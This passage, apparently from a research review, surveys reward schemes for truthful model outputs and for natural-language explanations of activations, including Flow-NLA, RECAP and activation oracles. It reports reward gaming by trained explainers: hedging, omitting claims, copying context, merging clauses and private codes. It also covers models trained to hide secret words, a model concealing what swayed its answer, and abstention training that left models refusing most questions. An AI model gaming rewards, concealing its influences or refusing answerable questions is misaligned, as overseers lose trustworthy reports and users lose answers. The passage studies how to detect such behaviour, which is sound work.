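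A reward for truth therefore has to include a reward for content. A relevance term can provide this if it is large enough to matter. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rewards coverage, measured with a checklist of facts that the original model could already state correctly. The model loses reward for omitting these facts, but the checklist does not push it to guess at others. Another option is to weight each true claim by how many possibilities it rules out, as in Denamganaï's measure of informativeness. In a biography, "The subject was a person" would then receive almost no reward. Developers also have to balance truth and content when they add fact-checking rewards to NLAs.

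### Rewards for admitting ignorance

A model can also make true or false claims about itself, and claims about whether it knows an answer are the simplest to test. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's probability of being right is *p*, the expected reward for answering is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1. This exceeds the 1 point for declining only when *p* is above two thirds.

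The results so far are poor. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, the original Llama model declined 81 per cent of the questions and answered 3.4 per cent correctly. After KnowRL training, it declined 82 per cent and answered 3.2 per cent correctly. In the method's original setting, several of Amatya and colleagues' training runs ended with the model refusing almost everything. The version that KnowRL's developers released scores higher on SimpleQA, but it declines most questions, and the score excludes refusals.

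FAITH uses several sampled answers to estimate whether a model knows the answer to a question, and rewards the model for declining when it doesn't. In a reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, the model never declined a SimpleQA question and got 95 per cent of them wrong. They could not rebuild every stage of the method, which may explain some of this failure.

A model can also state its confidence in each claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* first trains a model to give accurate probabilities and then rewards it for true claims. In the second stage, the reward applies only to the words of the claims, so that it doesn't distort the probabilities. The factuality reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so without this restriction a model could learn to call every claim certain without losing any reward.

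### True claims that give the wrong reason

These checks on steps and claims do not show why a model gave its answer. In the earlier example about Rome and New York, every step would score well under a process reward and every claim under a factuality reward, even though the model's answer depends on the user's opinion.

Yu and colleagues have tried rewarding two properties that are closer to this question. These are sufficiency and the dependence on the trace that they measured on the puzzles. To test sufficiency, they remove the final answer from the trace so that a second model cannot copy it. The second model then answers once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question together, and the trace passes if the two answers agree.

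Adding either property to the outcome reward improved that property without lowering accuracy, and usually improved the other property too. Sufficiency still rose when the researchers removed restatements of the question from the traces, so the model had not simply learned to copy the question. Worked examples also helped on eight tasks where outcome training had left both properties near zero. The researchers first trained the model on 64 solutions from a stronger model. After reinforcement learning, about 65 per cent of its traces were sufficient, compared with less than 10 per cent without the examples.

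The dependence reward could help in the Rome case. If the model had settled on "Rome" before writing anything, cutting the trace short would not change the answer, and the trace would receive little reward. But neither reward checks whether the steps are true. The sufficiency test requires only that the second model's answers agree, not that they are right.

A model could also earn all of these rewards while concealing what influenced it. Suppose a shopkeeper asks whether to close on Mondays and mentions wanting to. The model lists three true reasons for closing and then recommends it. The reasons are relevant, the recommendation follows from them, and the model would not have made it without writing them down. But if the shopkeeper had wanted to stay open, the same model would have listed three true reasons for staying open. To detect this, a developer would have to ask the question again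 without the shopkeeper's preference and compare the two answers.

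## Rewarding true claims in explanations of activations

Rewarding true claims is harder when the explanation describes an activation, because a judge usually has only the text that the model was processing. The judge can check "The guest waited an hour" against a hotel review, but it can't use the review to check "The model thinks the hotel is in Switzerland".

A reward based on the text can even make explanations less faithful to the activation. In the earlier example of the review, the activation had lost the length of the wait and wrongly represented the hotel as Swiss. Such a reward would encourage the verbalizer to mention the hour's wait, which it could only guess, and discourage it from mentioning Switzerland, although that would correctly report the model's mistake. Lek and colleagues warn that training on the source text would bias explanations away from information that only the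 activation can provide.

More accurate names could also make readers too trusting. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has heard that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts will treat an explanation as testimony, and the lack of one as proof of innocence. If training corrects the names but not the claims about motives, explanations will look more reliable but will be no more accurate about motives, where errors are hardest to catch.

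### Removing noise from an activation

Flow-NLA, the method of Lek and colleagues, keeps the idea of reconstruction but gives the reconstructor a harder and more informative task. It does not use the source text. The method is meant to reward partial information such as "east or west", which received no reward in the earlier example of four equally likely directions.

In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation *h*:

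*x* = *a* *h* + *b* ε, where *a*² + *b*² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and the reconstructor has to work out how much of *x* is noise. Suppose that the activation points east, at (1, 0), and that the noise has moved the copy to (0.55, 0.5), after correction for the factor *a*. This point is almost as close to north, at (0, 1), as it is to east. At the noise level in the paper's illustration (*b*/*a* = 0.6), the best possible estimates are:

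| Explanation | Probability of east | Best estimate of the activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | (0.48, 0.41) | 0.44 |
| "East or west" | 96% | (0.91, 0) | 0.008 |

The explanation rules out north, so the reconstructor no longer has to hedge between north and east. The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

reward = −½ ∫ (average squared error in the estimate of ε) dλ

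The variable λ is ln(*a*²/*b*²), and it runs from −8 (almost pure noise) to 8 (almost no noise). In the example, "east or west" raises the reward by about ln 2, or 0.69, which is the information gained by ruling out half of the possibilities. The middle of the range matters most, because a nearly clean copy reveals the activation without any explanation, and pure noise leaves only the average, as with the ordinary reward.

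This formula does not favour true claims over false ones. If a verbalizer wrote "north or south" for every activation that pointed east or west, the reconstructor would learn the convention and the reward would be the same as for a correct description. Lek and colleagues accept that their reward may still favour unsupported wording. The results were nevertheless better than the theory guarantees. The table compares the two rewards on the same target models. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are the number of unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages per explanation.

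| Target model | Reward | Classification | Continuation | Model's response | Confabulation rate | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 96.6 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 96.2 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5 | 96.0 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
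| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 95.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

The confabulation rate is 9 to 17 points lower with Flow-NLA than with the ordinary reward, while the average of the three usefulness scores differs by only about a point in either direction. But well over half of the claims still lack support. The confabulation rate rose during training with the ordinary reward, whereas with Flow-NLA it stayed near its starting level or fell below it. So Flow-NLA seems mainly to keep explanations from getting worse, and does less to correct their initial false claims.

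It is unclear why the new reward has this effect. Giving the verbalizer credit for true but partial claims may make it less likely to make specific guesses. Flow-NLA also scores explanations with a running average of recent versions of the reconstructor, while the ordinary method uses the latest version. Because the average changes more slowly, the verbalizer and reconstructor might have fewer chances to develop new conventions. Training with the ordinary reward and an averaged reconstructor would separate the two effects. Lek and colleagues also caution that differences in how they ran the models limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

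### Counting names that appear in the text

The most direct approach is to check the claims and add the result to the reward. The LessWrong experimenter who replaced the names and quotations in explanations from the Qwen 3.6-27B NLA also tried this. The new term is a simple share:

*g* = (names, numbers and similar details that occur in the source text) / (all such details in the explanation)

If an explanation mentions "Jake" and "17" and only "Jake" occurs in the text, *g* is 0.5. The table shows the results on text the NLA had not trained on.

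| Further training steps with the new term | *g* | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

The share of details found in the text more than tripled, and reconstruction did not get worse. This fits the theory, because a trained receiver can recover as much from true names as from false ones. Language models also compared explanations from before and after the change, and preferred the later ones 83.6 per cent of the time. This is useful extra evidence, because *g* was bound to rise once the NLA was training on it.

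The result is still preliminary. It comes from one NLA with an unusually low FVE. A second run with 800 more steps of the old reward would be a fairer comparison. There are also two ways to raise *g* without making explanations more informative.

One way to raise the share of true claims is to make fewer claims. Suppose that five explanations contain 40 names in total, five of them true. Deleting 28 of the false names raises the share of true names from 0.125 to 0.417 without adding any true ones. The steady FVE does not rule this out, because deleting a name that the reconstructor ignores leaves the FVE unchanged. Counting the true names per explanation, before and after, would show how much of the improvement came from omission.

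The second is to copy. The verbalizer never receives the text, so it can copy only what it recovers from the activation, and the last few words are the easiest to recover. An explanation that repeated them would score well on both *g* and reconstruction, but an auditor with the transcript would learn nothing from it. Word-for-word repetition of the context is already a degenerate solution under the ordinary reward, as Bazzani and Mossing note, and the new term adds to the incentive for it.

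Exact matching also ignores what the explanation says about a name. If the text says Alice lent Bob a book, the explanation "Bob lent Alice a book" gets full credit. Exact matching also gives no credit for "24" where the text has "two dozen".

### Judging every claim for a short time

A language model can judge whole claims instead of matching strings. Bazzani and Mossing took three NLAs for Qwen3-8B that had completed 500 rounds of ordinary training and trained them for 50 more. During these rounds, a judge rewarded claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalized claims that were verifiably false. The accuracy of verifiable claims improved substantially.

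The researchers first used the judge throughout training, but the explanations became vague and full of hedges. As with factuality rewards for written answers, a model can avoid penalties by claiming less. For example, nobody can show that "possibly some kind of official document" is false. Using the judge only in the final 50 rounds limits how vague the explanations can become, but the verbalizer still has an incentive to hedge.

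After the extra training, the NLAs were also clearly worse at naming concepts that had been artificially added to the target model's activations. Bazzani and Mossing use this test to check whether explanations report what is in an activation. The decline is what one would expect from a judge that has only the text, because the added concept does not appear in the text and looks like an invention. But the NLAs did not become meaningfully worse at naming the secret words of models trained to conceal them, even though those words are not in the text either. The test with the "mock license records" would be especially relevant, but its results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the NLA.

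A judge can also choose the most truthful of several finished explanations. When Dingeto tried this with five explanations, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7 to 68.8 per cent. Accurate explanations were too rare among the candidates for selection to help much. Reinforcement learning has a related problem at the start of training, since it can only strengthen what the verbalizer already writes some of the time.

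### Rewarding claims that the receiver uses

Dingeto also tried a reward that needs no source text. In the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction depends on very few of the specific claims in its explanations, so Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for clauses that the reconstruction does depend on. Dingeto tried two training methods, reinforcement learning and training the verbalizer on the best of several generated explanations.

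Both methods raised the score they were trained on, but a separate test of individual claims showed no improvement. Before training, the reconstruction depended on 2.1 per cent of claims at the middle threshold. After training, it depended on 2.5 per cent with one method and 2.0 per cent with the other, and both changes were well within the margin of error.

The verbalizer had reworded its explanations without changing their claims. Suppose an explanation reads "The owner is Mike. The pet is a dog. The passage comes from a newspaper", and only the first two sentences affect the reconstruction. If the verbalizer merges all three into "A newspaper passage about Mike's dog", the explanation has one clause, and deleting it makes the reconstruction much worse. The share of clauses that affect the reconstruction has risen from two thirds to 100 per cent, although the mention of a newspaper still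 contributes nothing to it.

Scoring single claims instead of clauses would remove this loophole. A more serious one would remain, because even a perfect measure of dependence would reward private codes, such as the false words in Dingeto's story about Mia.

### Changing the model instead of the explainer

A verbalizer can report only what it can extract from the activation, so Dingeto tried training the target model itself. The first attempt trained the model to keep its activations close to their reconstructions, so that the explanation would leave less out. This destroyed information, because a reconstruction lacks some of the facts in the original. After this training, new classifiers could no longer detect details in the activations that earlier classifiers had detected, even though the model still predicted text as well as before.

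The more successful method, RECAP, adds simple linear classifiers to the target model during its training. Each one reads the activation and predicts a fact that the developer has chosen, such as the place in a story. The model then learns to reduce two losses at once:

total loss = (loss from predicting text) + *w* × (loss from predicting the chosen facts)

The weight *w* controls how much the model gives up to keep these facts easy to read. The correct answers come from the text, so the model cannot satisfy the second term by being consistent with its own explanations.

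In the synthetic stories, the method worked almost perfectly for the chosen facts. After RECAP training, a new NLA correctly placed Mia in the forest with a compass. Dingeto found no private codes in any of the five runs with RECAP, and the model's text prediction was barely worse. The table shows the number of false claims in one test with 400 activations for each model.

| Claims about | Ordinary model | Model with RECAP |
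|---|---|---|
| Name, place and object, which the model had already read | 733 of 1,200 | 0 of 1,200 |
| Activity and ending, which it had not yet read | 698 of 800 | 706 of 800 |

The second row shows that even with RECAP, the verbalizer names an ending every time and is nearly always wrong. RECAP gives the verbalizer facts to report, but doesn't train it to omit the claim when it has no such facts. An auditor can disregard these claims only after establishing that the reconstruction doesn't depend on them.

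The results carried over only in part to Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 common content words and trained the model to keep track of which had appeared in the last 64 tokens. A newly trained classifier could then rank a passage with a given word above one without it 97 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 77 to 80 per cent for a model without RECAP. Any harm to text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero with 64 words, but clearly noticeable with 512.

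The explanations improved less than the activations. With RECAP, 44 per cent of the chosen words that the verbalizer mentioned had appeared in the text, compared with 6 per cent without it. The verbalizer mentioned 29 per cent of the words that had appeared, up from 7 per cent. At the same level of coverage, a classifier that read the activation directly was right about 80 per cent of the time, so the verbalizer failed to convey much of the information available to it. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap. False words that the reconstruction depended on also remained common.

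These results suggest that an auditor who wants to know about a particular fact should train a classifier for it and use the explanation mainly to decide what to look for. Dingeto also found that such a classifier could still catch most false claims about the chosen words even when someone had edited the explanations to keep the reconstruction score high. But the protection covers only facts that the developer thought of in advance, and it has to be maintained during further training. When Pythia continued training without the extra classifiers, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, but applying them at every tenth step preserved most of it.

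RECAP also cannot show that the model uses a fact. Swapping the relevant activations between inputs barely changed Pythia's behaviour, so a fact can be easy to read from activations even if it has little effect on what the model does.

### Questions with known answers

An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives another model's activations along with a question and answers in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples of three kinds:

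- Questions about the instructions at the start of a conversation, such as what tone the assistant should take.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations.

The researchers know the right answer in every case, so a false answer raises the training loss directly. Training doesn't involve a reconstructor, so the oracle can't develop a private code with one.

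The main question is whether the oracle's accuracy about checkable facts extends to facts that no text reveals. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on 20 models that each hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models like these, but it named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the next best method that examines a model's internals. This is encouraging evidence that the skill transfers, although the oracle was still wrong about four times in five.

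Training an oracle on questions with known answers does not prevent it from guessing. Suppose the training data include a question about a pet owner's name, but the activation contains no trace of the name. The oracle then minimizes its loss by spreading probability over plausible names. It learns not to say "The activation does not show this" because that is never the right answer in the training data.

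Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the original training data made this problem worse. Many questions were about details of a long prompt that probably could not be recovered from the activations. The resulting oracles gave some answers that were specific but false and others that were too generic to be called wrong. Reducing one fault can worsen the other, because an oracle can avoid false answers by being vague and avoid vague answers by guessing.

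The researchers replaced these questions with ones more likely to be answerable from the activations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one of the target model's chains of thought and had it split the text in two. Claude then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on it. For example, the first part might end just before the model abandons an approach, and the question might be what it will try next.

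Hallucinations became more common at first, apparently because the new oracle made more specific statements that could be false. Three further changes helped: training on text the target model had written, using activations from five layers instead of one, and giving the activations more weight in the oracle's input. With all the changes, the score for avoiding false answers rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. The score for specific answers rose from 0.08 to 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance, but the answers were still often vague.

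Part of the improvement came from giving the oracle more activations, which left fewer gaps for it to fill with invented details. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations fell roughly in line with the number of activations supplied. Bazzani and Mossing applied the same idea to their NLAs, giving them activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions.

Attempts to reward good answers directly were less successful. Bauer and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a judge that checked whether answers were specific, falsifiable, useful and not obviously wrong, and whether they changed when the activations came from a different context. Some test scores rose and others fell. They also trained the oracle on pairs of better and worse answers, but it often collapsed into repetitive output. Bauer and colleagues identify the judge as the main obstacle, because it could not reliably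 distinguish good answers from bad ones even with explicit criteria.

### Agreement across repeated answers

Checking whether repeated answers agree can help users decide which ones to trust, and it requires no further training. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This filter raised the share of correct answers from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but it kept only 19.4 per cent of the items. It therefore discarded roughly three fifths of the correct answers along with nearly all the wrong ones.

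This tradeoff is worthwhile for an auditor who can tolerate missing things but not raising false alarms. It is less useful to someone who needs an answer about every model.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared measures of confidence on four oracles. One measure was agreement, the share of 20 answers that matched. Among the methods for free-text answers that needed no labelled examples, agreement came closest to the actual chance of being right. The oracles' stated confidence was useless. In one pair of answers about a model that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle gave 100 per cent confidence for both the right answer and the wrong one, while agreement was 75 per cent for the right answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one.

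Agreement, like repetition across neighbouring tokens, cannot be used to detect a mistake that the explainer makes every time. It would also be a dangerous training reward on its own, since a model could maximise it by giving the same answer to every question.

Torrielli and colleagues got their best results from a different task, in which they gave each oracle a list of the 20 possible words and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. Accuracy rose on every oracle and more than doubled on one. The method needs a list that contains the right answer, which an auditor searching for an unknown motive will not have. But it shows that an explainer can distinguish the right account from others even when it does not write that account unprompted.

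### Training against false rivals

Denamganaï's proposal also relies on choosing between accounts. During NLA training, a listener would compare a true account of the activation with fluent false ones, each differing from it in a single claim. The verbalizer would get a higher reward when its explanation led the listener to choose the true account. The training could start from existing NLAs.

The example of Mike and his dog shows how this would change the incentives. Suppose that a fixed reader of English gives an account a score of 1 if the explanation states it, 0 if the explanation rules it out and 0.5 if the explanation leaves it open. The two accounts are "The owner is Mike", which is true, and "The owner is Anna". With a required margin of 0.5, the loss described earlier becomes:

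| Explanation | Score of the true account | Score of the false account | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mike has a dog" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Someone has a dog" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Mike" or "Anna" at random | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.75 on average |
| "Anna has a dog" | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

A true claim earns the most reward, and saying nothing earns more than guessing. The ordinary reward does not rank them this way. This ranking depends on keeping the reader fixed, because a reader trained with the verbalizer could learn what the swapped names stand for.

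The proposal appears to be untested. Denamganaï has run one related experiment, in which a simple classifier on the reconstructor's output distinguished original explanations from reworded ones with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. The usual similarity score reached only 0.53, so it misses information that the reconstructor's output contains. But the rewording kept the meaning, so the classifier had learned to recognise wording rather than falsehood. Training against rivals could go wrong in the same way if one model wrote all the true accounts and another wrote all the false ones. Having the same model rewrite both would remove that clue from the wording.

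The rival explanations also have to be false and the originals true. When Denamganaï had a model change one claim in an explanation, a judge confirmed that the meaning had changed in only 48 per cent of cases. Some edits only replaced a word with a synonym, such as "benefits" with "advantages", so training on them would penalise a true explanation. The originals are a bigger problem, because most of their specific claims are already unsupported. True explanations would have to be drawn from the text or carefully checked.

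Using the text brings back the difficulty about internal states. Denamganaï suggests that researchers could avoid it by causing the internal state themselves. They could take one conversation and push the model's activations towards a helpful character in one copy and a hostile character in another. Both copies have the same transcript, so only the activations can show which description is true, and the researchers already know the answer. They would still need to check that the push worked, for instance by reading what the model writes next. Activations altered in this way may also differ from those of a model that is hostile without being pushed.

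The table compares the signals. For RECAP, the reward applies to the target model and not to the explanation.

| Signal | What it rewards | Result so far | What it leaves unpunished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-NLA | Text that helps to remove noise from an activation | Confabulation 9 to 17 points lower than with the ordinary reward, with similar usefulness | False wording that the receiver can use |
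| Share of names found in the text | Names and numbers that occur in the source | A rise from 0.124 to 0.417 with the same FVE, in one NLA | Omission, copying and false statements about real names |
| Judge's verdict on each claim | Claims that are true of the text | Greater accuracy after 50 rounds, but vague explanations after longer use | Hedging and false claims about the internal state |
| Dependence on clauses | Clauses that affect the reconstruction | A higher score without greater dependence on single claims | Merged sentences and private codes |
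| RECAP | Activations that reveal chosen facts | No false claims about those facts in the story test, and 44% of stated words true with Pythia-160M | Invented claims about everything else |
| Questions with known answers | Correct answers to the training questions | Secret word named 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other internal method | Guesses about facts that the activation does not contain |
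| False rivals | Explanations that favour a true account over a false one | No known training run | Errors that none of the rivals contains |
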